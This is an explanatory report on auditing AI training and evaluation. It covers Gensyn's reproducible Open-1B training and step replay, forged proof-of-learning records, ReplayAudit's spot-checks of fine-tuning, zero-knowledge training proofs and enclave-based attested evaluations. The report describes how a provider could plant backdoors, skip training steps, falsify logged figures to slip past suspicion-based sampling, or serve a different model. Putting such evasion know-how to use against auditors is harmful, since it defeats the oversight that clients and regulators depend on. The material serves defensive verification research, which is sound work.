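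Verde is less convenient for auditing a model that already exists, because someone other than the developer would have to repeat the entire training run before the referee had two results to compare. Srivastava and colleagues' auditor also has to repeat the whole run. If every provider in Verde is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result.

The scheme also requires honest providers with different machines to get the same results, bit for bit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps (Reproducible Operators), a library that performs calculations in the same order on every machine. The 2025 version worked with 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100 GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory.

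### How Open-1B gets the same bits on different machines

Gensyn later extended RepOps to a cluster of GPUs and used it to train Open-1B, which it released in September 2026. Open-1B's software makes every machine follow the same rules instead of logging how one machine rounded.

| What can differ between machines | Rule in Open-1B |
|---|---|
| Order of a sum | Add in one fixed order |
| Rounding of a × b + c | Round after the multiplication and again after the addition |
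| Extremely small numbers | Treat them as zero |
| Random numbers | Compute each one from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Averages | Multiply by a reciprocal calculated in advance; never divide |
| Order of the training data | Use one sequence, whatever the number of GPUs |
| Sums across GPUs | Combine the parts in a fixed order |

RepOps can add in a fixed order and still run calculations in parallel, because each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. The GPU works on many entries at once but adds the terms of each entry in order.

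Open-1B also performs many of its multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't affect the result. In one part of the training calculation, the software similarly adds values in a 64-bit format with a fixed number of decimal places.

For very small numbers, Gensyn made every machine follow Apple's GPUs, since the others can also treat them as zero.

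Averages need a rule because ordinary processors divide, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by a reciprocal, and rounding can make the results differ. On a machine that keeps four digits, for example, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but the reciprocal of 3 is stored as 0.3333, and 3 × 0.3333 is 0.9999.

A conventional random number generator updates an internal state after each draw, so the result depends on how the GPU divides the work. Open-1B computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so any machine can produce the thousandth number without producing the first 999.

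The order of the training data also depends only on the seed and the list of data files. The software uses the seed to choose which source supplies the next document and to shuffle the documents within each source. It joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With 48 GPUs, window 60 goes to GPU 12, the remainder when 60 is divided by 48. With eight GPUs, it would go to GPU 4 but contain the same text.

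### Replaying one step on one device

Gensyn trained Open-1B on six computers, or nodes, with eight H100 GPUs each. In the main phase of training, one step used 1,152 windows of text. Each GPU processed 24 of them in six batches of four. To replay a step, an auditor's single device does the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another:

1. It loads the state of the run just before the step, including the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the position in the data.
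2. It processes GPU 0's first batch and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to predict the text better. It does the same for the other five batches and combines the results.
3. It repeats this for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each total to the running sum in order. It then averages the sum, which gives the result for the first node.
4. It does the same for the other five nodes and combines the six results in the order the cluster used. If the nodes are A to F, this is ((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F).
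5. It averages the result, uses the optimizer to update the weights, and compares the digest of the new state with the one that Gensyn published for that step.

The device keeps a few partial sums instead of all 48 gradients, which reduces the memory it needs, and it can store the sums it isn't using on disk. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers, and ordinary x86 and Arm processors.

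Gensyn's digests cover the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients. If the developer had secretly added a document to a batch, the gradient would almost certainly differ and the digests would not match. The developer couldn't blame the mismatch on rounding, because machines running the same training step should get exactly the same result.

### The training run and its cost

Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, publishing a digest for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The run included 27.8 days of training over a 29.5-day period.

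Engineering problems interrupted the run, and the team completed it in seven segments. After each restart from a checkpoint, the cluster repeated some earlier steps, and the team compared the new digests with the old ones to check the restart. This was a useful test of the software, but it doesn't show that different types of hardware would produce the same digests.

To measure how much reproducibility slows training, Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model. The table gives training speeds in tokens per second, excluding the time spent on digests.

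| Number of nodes | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | PyTorch speed ÷ 8-bit RepOps speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 |

The ratio falls from 6.8 to 5.2 mainly because PyTorch slows down more than RepOps when the nodes exchange data over a slow network. Both figures compare 8-bit RepOps with 16-bit PyTorch, so they understate how much reproducibility alone slows training. When both used 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one node.

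The much smaller slowdown for the Llama model in 2025 came from a comparison in which both sides used 32-bit numbers. Developers commonly train with shorter number formats to save time and memory.

Computing the digests added about 6 seconds to each step. On six nodes, this took up 21% of the total time and reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second. PyTorch without digests was 6.7 times faster, and at that rate the run would have taken about four days instead of 27.8. Gensyn hopes to remove most of the 6 seconds by computing the digests on the GPUs.

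Using six nodes also increased the overhead, because combining gradients in fixed pairs works best when the number of nodes is a power of two. In a separate test, this operation took 1.6 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method on four nodes and 3.5 times as long on six.

The 8-bit numbers made training cheaper but appear to have affected the model. Donaghy and colleagues also trained the PyTorch version on the same data in the same order, and the two versions' final losses (a measure of how badly they predict the next token) differed by about 0.2 nats. If the 8-bit version was worse, as seems likely, it gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average.

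### Scores and an exact re-evaluation

Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B with OLMo 2 1B, an open-data model of similar size. They used the version of each model from the end of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Test | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 400 billion | 4 trillion |
| Average of ten tests in the OLMo 2 report | 25.4 | 31.9 |
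| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 30.0 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25.9 | 26.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.2 | 26.1 |

Open-1B is weaker overall than OLMo 2, but it was trained on a tenth as much data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to reproducible training. Testing Open-1B against an OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on around 400 billion tokens would give a better estimate, although the models also differ in design and data.

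Some individual scores also need careful interpretation. Neither model did much better on MMLU than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Open-1B's lead on ARC-Challenge may come from the question format. The researchers tried two formats for most of the multiple-choice tests and reported the better score, while the published OLMo 2 figures did not always use the same format.

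For a fairer comparison, the team itself tested a public OLMo 2 checkpoint from step 1,907,359 of training. It used a fixed version of OLMES, a standard set of tests with software to run them. On the ten OLMES tests, OLMo 2 averaged 61.5 and Open-1B averaged 50.1.

The rerun also reproduced OLMo 2's published MMLU score of 26.9. A different organisation was able to re-evaluate the model with just the public weights, a fixed version of the test software and the same question format, without the training data or RepOps. A match to one decimal place doesn't prove that every answer was the same, but it would be enough to confirm a published score.

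Donaghy and colleagues identify the checkpoint by its name, step and token count, but give no digest. An auditor who repeats the test should also record the digest of the weights.

Gensyn also offers software that lets a model produce identical results on different machines. Ortega, Decker and Boneville suggest using it to rerun an evaluation when a model's score changes, and say that it supports more than 40 open models. The software could have settled the hypothetical dispute over refusal rates, but only if the developer had used it for the original test in March.

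### How long an audit would take

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long one device takes to replay a step, so the times below are rough estimates based on their measured speed on one node. Its eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,260 per GPU. The estimates assume that a single H100 works as fast as each GPU did in the node, and they leave out the time for computing digests.

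| Task on one H100 | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Replay one step in the main phase (4.72 million tokens) | 15 minutes |
| Replay one step in the last tenth of training (9.44 million tokens) | 30 minutes |
| Start at the previous checkpoint and replay up to and including a random main-phase step | 12.6 hours on average |
| Replay the whole run | 880 days |

The third figure is much larger than the first because Gensyn published checkpoints only every 100 steps. To check the 60th step after a checkpoint, an auditor first has to replay the 59 before it. Checking a random step means replaying an average of 50.5 steps, including the step itself.

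Checking only the first step after each checkpoint saves time but covers about 1% of the run. A developer who expected this could put undeclared data anywhere in the other 99%. An auditor could still use the published digests to identify the faulty step, but only by replaying it.

Gensyn's solution is to share the work among many auditors, each of whom certifies individual steps. Volunteers who chose steps at random would often replay the same preceding steps, so it would be more efficient to assign each volunteer one of the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints. One H100 could replay a main-phase stretch in about 25 hours. Stretches in the last tenth of training would take longer because their steps are larger, so 810 H100s would need about two days for the whole audit.

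A full replay would still take about 880 GPU-days, compared with about 1,330 for the original run. The replay figure is lower because a single device doesn't have to exchange data with others and the estimate leaves out digests. Larger models would take much longer to replay. Marin's Snowball trained on 10 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as Open-1B. Even if each token took no longer to replay, one GPU would need about 60 years.

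### Does a matching replay make the model trustworthy?

Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model, and say an audit guarantees that the developer trained it exactly as declared. A complete replay would rule out several kinds of deception, such as training on undeclared data. The developer also couldn't hide an earlier model in the starting weights, as a developer could with Atlas, because the auditor can compute those weights from the seed, 42.

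But a replay doesn't show that the declared data are harmless. Open-1B's data come from four public collections with 332 million documents in total, and about 80% of the tokens are from the web. Gensyn relied largely on the filters that the makers of those collections had already applied. If an attacker had slipped a malicious web page past those filters, every honest replay would reproduce its effect on the model.

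Publishing the data does make such a page easier to investigate. An auditor can search the collections for it and use the fixed data order to work out when the model was trained on it. No document appears more than once in the run, so the auditor could compare the checkpoints just before and after that point to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A search would also show whether the training data contained test questions.

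The published copy of the data also has to stay intact. If Gensyn had to remove a document for legal reasons, new auditors could no longer replay the step that used it. They also couldn't check the later steps before the next checkpoint, because they wouldn't have the right starting state.

Software errors can also pass an audit. During an earlier attempt to train the model, a bug in Gensyn's code set part of the gradient to zero. The team noticed because the gradients slowly grew during training. A replay with the same code would have repeated the bug on every machine and produced matching digests.

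For this reason, auditors need to inspect the software as well as run it. Donaghy and colleagues say they have released the full training code, but their conclusion calls RepOps a "proprietary library". The term refers to who controls the library, so auditors may still be able to read its source code. If they can't, a matching replay shows that the library behaves consistently, but they have to trust Gensyn about what it calculates. A separate implementation that produced the same digests would be stronger evidence, and the paper explains many of the rules it would have to follow.

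The audit also covers only pretraining. A chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may be harder to replay. Feuer reports that open software for reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, is less mature than what leading laboratories use, and that little high-quality data for it is public. A developer would have to make post-training reproducible too before an auditor could check how the March model learned to refuse requests.

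Gensyn has a commercial interest in convincing people that its methods work. In *Verde*, a company post about the earlier paper, Gensyn says it wants to create a global market for computing power and needs a way to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a related business in which people trade on the answers to questions and AI models decide who was right. The trading fees go towards buying back Gensyn's digital token, and the system permanently destroys 70% of the tokens it buys.

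This interest matters most for claims that outsiders haven't checked, such as agreement across all the supported machines. Anyone can test that claim with the published checkpoints and audit program, and a mismatch would be easy to demonstrate. But Donaghy and colleagues report no outside replay. No independent audit appears to have followed the release, although volunteers may have recorded checks in Gensyn's audit app.

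## ReplayAudit: checking a fine-tuning run by repeating some of its steps

Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining, but many companies start from a finished model and pay a provider to adapt it. Suppose a law firm sends a provider 10,000 sample questions with answers to fine-tune a model on. The firm may get only API access to the resulting model, not its weights. A dishonest provider could skip training steps to save money, use a cheaper base model or plant a backdoor. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, point out that even an honest provider can't prove that it did the agreed work.

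A plausible training log is weak evidence of how the provider ran the fine-tuning, since the provider writes the log. The firm could repeat the whole run and compare the weights, but it hired the provider to avoid needing the hardware for a full run. Repeating only some of the steps takes less computation.

### Proof-of-learning and its critics

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this kind of check to settle who trained a disputed model and to check the work of hired computers. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used at each step. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next set and measures the distance between its result and the saved weights. Rounding usually prevents an exact match, so the verifier accepts any distance below a chosen threshold.

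To save time, the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Honest training tends to change the weights gradually, so Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to show up as unusually large changes. They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was wrong. The team, which included several of the original authors, produced false records that passed, using a small fraction of the computation that training requires. The threshold has to be loose enough for honest trainers to pass, and without a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, nobody can set it tightly enough to exclude every false record. Checking only the largest changes is also weak, because a forger who knows the rule can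 predict which changes the verifier will check.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure. They suggested relying more on cryptography, for example by making trainers commit to their data in advance.

### Commit, seal, then sample

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a preprint from Shenzhen University, replace the threshold with an exact comparison and choose the steps to check only after the provider has fixed its records. They study LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The protocol has five stages:

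1. The client and provider agree on the base model, settings, number of steps and rules for choosing which steps to check. The client publishes a digest of its dataset.
2. After each training step, the provider makes a record containing digests of the data and of the training state before and after the step. The record also gives the loss and the size of the change to the weights. Each record is linked to the previous one by a digest. The provider saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
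3. When training ends, the provider seals the run by giving the auditor a digest that covers all the records and another for the final weights.
4. The auditor then draws the steps to check, using a public source of random numbers that nobody could have predicted when the provider sealed the run.
5. For each chosen step, the provider hands over the preceding checkpoint and the data and records from there on. The auditor restores the checkpoint, repeats the training up to the chosen step and compares the results with the records. A mismatch or a missing file fails the audit.

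If the provider knew in advance which steps would be drawn, it could do those honestly and invent the rest. It must also be allowed to seal only once, or it could keep making new seals until a draw missed its bad steps. The general method is older than machine learning audits. Jin and colleagues trace it to spot checks on remote computers, and describe volunteer computing projects that mixed in tasks with known answers.

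If a run saves a checkpoint every five steps, an auditor who draws step 34 starts from checkpoint 30 and repeats steps 31 to 34. An auditor who draws step 36 starts from checkpoint 35 and repeats only that step, but also repeats steps 31 to 35 to confirm the loss at step 35, because the auditor uses changes in loss to decide which steps look suspicious.

### Why the saved weights are not enough

A replay needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights, because many optimizers, including the one in these experiments, store running averages of past gradients. In a simplified optimizer, the new average might be 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest gradient. If the old average for a weight is 2 and the latest gradient is 1, the new average is 1.9. An auditor who restored only the weights and started the average at zero would get 0.1 and change that weight by a nineteenth of the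 correct amount.

The checkpoint holds the position in the learning-rate schedule, along with the random-number and data-position state that any replay needs. The records include a digest of the whole state because a dishonest provider could tamper with any part they left out. Xia and colleagues tested this by altering the optimizer's averages or the data position in copies of an honest run and resealing the copies, and the auditor's replay exposed the changes.

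LoRA makes these checkpoints small because the base weights don't change and the auditor can identify them by a single digest. A checkpoint for a model with 7 billion parameters took up about 61 megabytes.

### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose a run has N steps, of which k are bad, and the auditor draws s of them at random. The chance of drawing at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

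where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The fraction is the chance that every drawn step is good.

With 200 steps and ten checks, 190 steps remain unchecked. A single bad step is among them with probability 190/200, or 95%, so the auditor catches it 5% of the time. With five bad steps, all five escape with probability

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) = 77.17%,

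which leaves a 22.83% chance of catching at least one.

| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance of drawing one in ten checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |

The true chance of detection can be higher because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. For one pattern of five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculated that ten random checks would cover at least one skipped update 55% of the time.

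Sampling works best against a provider that cheats often. If the provider skipped half of the 200 steps to save money, checking ten steps at random would expose it more than 99.9% of the time. A provider that wants to plant a backdoor may need to tamper with only a few steps, since a few data points can be enough. Later steps don't count as bad if the provider computes them correctly from the tampered weights, so few steps are bad even though the damage lasts to the end of the run.

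### Tests on real fine-tuning runs

An exact comparison is fair only if an honest run can be repeated exactly. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps using the same type of GPU and the same software as the original runs, and got identical bits every time. They tested three open models, with 900 steps each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B.

This exactness slows the provider's training whether or not an audit follows. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training took 13.4% longer than usual on texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% longer on texts of 2,048. Nearly all of the extra time came from forcing the GPU to calculate repeatably, while making the records added less than 1%. Open-1B's slowdown was much greater, but its software also has to produce the same bits on different kinds of hardware.

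To test the whole procedure, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the change in the weights at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. After sealing the run, they picked ten steps at random, favouring those that looked unusual. They picked steps 35 and 51 but not 19.

The first seven steps passed. At step 35 the record gave the size of the change as zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the audit failed and stopped. It had repeated 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. In separate checks, the auditor's program also detected the faults at steps 19 and 51, and an honest step passed. The trial shows that the parts of the system work together, but a single draw can't show how often an audit would catch a cheat.

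### When checking suspicious steps first backfires

To find bad steps with fewer checks, Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how unusual their reported changes in loss and weights are. The most unusual 15% form a high-suspicion group, which receives about 80% of the checks. The auditor draws the rest from all the remaining steps. The provider can fail only on the result of a replay, so a high rank doesn't count as evidence of cheating.

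ReplayAudit tested the ranking on six 200-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, each with five altered steps. In three of the runs, the learning rate was multiplied by four at those steps, and the ranking put three of the five in the high-suspicion group each time. Ten checks would then have a 64% chance of catching at least one altered step, compared with 22.83% for a purely random draw.

In each of the other three runs, they skipped the update at five steps. The high-suspicion group contained none of these steps in two runs and one in the third. When it contains none, eight of the ten checks cannot find a skipped update. The other two come from the remaining 192 steps, so the chance of finding one is 5.15%, less than a quarter of the chance with random sampling.

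The researchers then timed audits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many checks were needed for at least a 90% chance of including an altered step.

| Cheating to be caught | Random checks | Checks favouring suspicious steps | Median audit time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s → 135 s | −49% |
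| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s → 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s → 365 s | +38% |

Xia and colleagues chose these numbers using their knowledge of which steps they had altered and how suspicious those steps looked, which a real auditor would not have. An auditor who settled on 12 checks because that was enough to catch changes to the learning rate would be much less likely to catch skipped updates. The timings all come from audits of one honest run, so no audit could finish early by finding a fault. They therefore measure how long a given number of checks takes, but not how often the auditor would catch a cheat.

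A provider can also make its bad steps look ordinary by reporting false figures for them. Replaying such a step would reveal the false figures, but the auditor is less likely to choose it. When the researchers falsified the figures for the steps with altered learning rates, the high-suspicion group contained none of those steps. Reaching a 90% chance of detection then took 92 checks out of 200, compared with 74 for random sampling.

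For a run as short as 100 steps, replaying every step once in order may be better than sampling. The prototype handles each chosen step separately and often repeats the same work. When it checked all 100 steps, it performed 395 step replays and took 766 seconds. At that rate, a single pass through the run would take about 194 seconds, which is less than the 265 seconds the random audit took.

Sampling saves more in long runs. If 1% of 10,000 steps are bad, about 230 random checks give a 90% chance of selecting at least one bad step. At roughly four replayed steps per check, the auditor would repeat about 900 steps, less than a tenth of the run. If only one of the 10,000 steps were bad, a 90% chance of selecting it would take 9,000 checks.

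### What the auditor needs and what can escape

The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, plus the base model and the relevant checkpoints and data. A company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to share the model, checkpoints or data. AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, avoids the need to share them by repeating parts of the run inside a trusted execution environment on the provider's side, so the client receives only the verdict. It splits the model into groups of layers and the run into short stretches of steps, because the protected memory can't hold a whole large model.

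AFTUNE accepts results within a tolerance, which raises the problem that Fang and colleagues identified. Checking short segments should help, since rounding errors have less time to build up. But AFTUNE does without the exact comparison that ReplayAudit uses to rule out small deliberate changes.

As with Open-1B, a matching replay doesn't show that the declared data are harmless. The researchers included declared poisoned data in their simulations as a control and, as they expected, the detection rate was zero. The protocol also offers no protection if the auditor and provider collude, for instance by agreeing before training on which steps to check.

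The prototype lacks two safeguards of the full design. It picks which steps to repeat using random numbers from a local computer instead of a public source, so a third party has to trust the auditor's account of how they were picked. It also checks that the data match the provider's records, but not that they belong to the dataset the client committed to. The law firm could check this itself if it kept a copy of its dataset.

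Even after a clean audit, the provider could answer the firm's requests with a different model, because a firm with only API access can't check the digest in the seal.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider show that it trained the model correctly without revealing its weights or data. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the provider claims that matrix A times matrix B equals C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and C has rows (4, 2) and (10, 4). The client can pick a random list of numbers, say (1, 1), multiply B by it to get (2, 2), and then multiply A by that to get (6, 14). Multiplying C by (1, 1) also gives (6, 14), so the claim passes. One such test can miss a wrong entry in C, but several are unlikely to.

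In this example the client can see the matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses related random checks on numbers that the provider has committed to but keeps hidden, and it handles more complicated functions with lookup tables. Its proofs cover the calculation of the model's output, the gradients and the weight updates in LoRA fine-tuning, for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

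The main drawback is computing time. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, report that it takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, which would be about 7 to 14 hours for a 200-step run. Replaying a step of their own 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.6 seconds, or 12 minutes for 200 steps. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the models and settings differ.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter time of 17 to 31 seconds per step. Its method combines the proofs for all the steps into one file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which a client can check in under 200 milliseconds. The proof is tied to a digest of the dataset, so the provider can't use other data without being detected. To be practical, the method replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction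 error, by 2% to 3%.

A proof of every step can catch a single bad step that a sampled audit might miss, but it doesn't show that the agreed data are harmless. Proving only a random sample of steps would take less computation but could still miss a rare fault. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system, VeriML, that takes this approach.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding for large language models, so *zkLLMPoT* tests the finished model instead. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't adapt the model to the test. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the measured operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained.

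In the invented dispute, a developer who had committed to its weights in March could use such a proof in November without showing the auditor the weights. But the proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model that customers used. It can establish the probability that the model assigns to a particular refusal, which is different from counting how many of 1,000 replies a judge marks as refusals. It also doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on the test requests before committing to the weights.

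## Attestable Audits: tying a test result to undisclosed weights

zkLLMPoT lets the developer hide its weights, but the auditor has to give the developer the test texts to run the model on. Many auditors want to keep their questions out of training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it tested. Developers rarely give out copies of their weights. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a stolen copy could also be misused, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

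Suppose the developer in the invented dispute won't release the March weights and the auditor won't reveal the 1,000 requests. A regulator would then have to rely on a score computed from weights and requests it can't see.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose that both parties load their files into a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the kind of protected hardware that Atlas uses to record training stages. Neither party can look inside. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement of the score and the digests of the files used.

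### How an enclave shows what it is running

The processor's maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The computer's owner cannot read this memory, even with full control of the operating system outside the enclave.

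Remote attestation lets an auditor elsewhere check the enclave before sending it anything:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a digest of the next layer before running it. These digests are called measurements.
2. The enclave creates a key pair for receiving encrypted files.
3. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the enclave's public key and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
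4. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values. If they match, the auditor encrypts the test so that only this enclave can read it.

A measurement is useful only if the auditor knows which software it stands for. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be public and its builds to be reproducible, so that anyone can compile the source code and get the same digest. The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so the auditor has to trust the chip maker for those.

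The measurements describe what the enclave loaded, which may differ from what it runs later. For example, Trask and colleagues point out that if an enclave permits remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the auditor has checked the report. The software must therefore block logins and restrict outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own test software, because the digest would no longer match. That would require the enclave to keep measuring the software during the test.

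### The three steps of an attested audit

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a different enclave carries out each step:

1. **Prepare the model.** This step is optional. The developer sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, which quantises them and signs the digests of the full and quantised versions. Others can then confirm that one came from the other.
2. **Run the test.** The developer loads the weights, and the auditor loads the questions and scoring code. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither party's code can interfere with the signing. It publishes the total score and an attestation in a public log, then shuts down.
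3. **Serve the audited model.** The enclave gets the attestation from the log and refuses any weights with a different digest. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with a signed statement that links the model, prompt, reply and audit score.

The last step would let users of a hosted model detect when its weights had changed but its name had not. A user who received a harmful reply could also prove to a regulator that the reply came from the audited model. But the provider would have to run its public service inside enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than running one test there.

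The design has six security goals:

| Goal | What it requires | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the weights and model code | It includes their digests |
| Audit verifiability | The score belongs to an approved version of the test | The attestation includes a digest of the questions and scoring code |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test stay secret | Each party encrypts its files for the enclave |
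| Transparency | Outsiders can see which versions took part | A public log lists the digests, and anyone can rebuild the enclave's software |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session reaches another | Every session starts in a new enclave with empty memory |
| Output verifiability | Users can check where a reply came from | The enclave signs a statement for each reply |

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix doesn't fully implement the second goal. It signs the digests of the model and the test but publishes the score separately, so someone could pair a genuine attestation with a false score. A working system has to sign the score too, as the main text describes. Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that users might be able to extract information about the weights by sending many prompts.

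### What the prototype cost

The researchers built a prototype with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of this technology, which had no access to a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits to fit in memory, and sent it 500 prompts each from MMLU, the summarisation test XSum, and ToxicChat, which measures how often a model gives toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

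| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores without an enclave, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining difference came from the lack of a GPU. The paper's summary gives a cost of 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for four cores without an enclave. By the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

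If each of the 1,000 requests in the March test took 200 tokens, including the reply, the test would take about 30 hours in the enclave and about 17 minutes on the GPU. The enclave run would cost less than $12, so for a test of this size the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price.

The enclave itself doesn't appear to cause the lower accuracy, since the same 4-bit model also scored below the GPU version on ordinary processors. Attestable Audits attributes the gap to quantisation and to differences in how much text the model could read at once. Some replies also gave no recognisable answer, and excluding them raised accuracy in the enclave to 57.4%. The 4-bit model's summaries were also less similar to the reference summaries, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.58 on the GPU.

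These differences matter if the developer tests the quantised model but serves the full one. The attestation from the first step proves that the two are related, but not that they behave alike. Liu and Tsai's study of quantised files described an attack that makes a model harmful only after quantisation, so the developer should test the version it serves.

### GPUs and larger models

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. The overhead measured since then is much lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection slowed MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, by about 3% on eight B200 GPUs and 1.5% on four.

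This takes careful configuration. Standard software lost 30% to 40% of its performance in some set-ups, much of it because the processor encrypts every command it sends to the GPU. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection made a step 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them together, protection made a step only 4% longer.

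Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology. They did not test whether the protection was secure or measure how long start-up and attestation took.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both. The unencrypted links limit the use of H100 enclaves for models too large for one GPU.

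Some auditors want to examine a model's internal calculations as well as its replies. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of enclave services, reports that the think tank Pour Demain used its product to test such an audit and measured an overhead of 33% to 38%.

### Google's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's commercial models, in an enclave with a single H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context.

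An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used only public files, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model was GPT-2 and the test had five rows of data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and run the test. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing the computation and agreeing to it.

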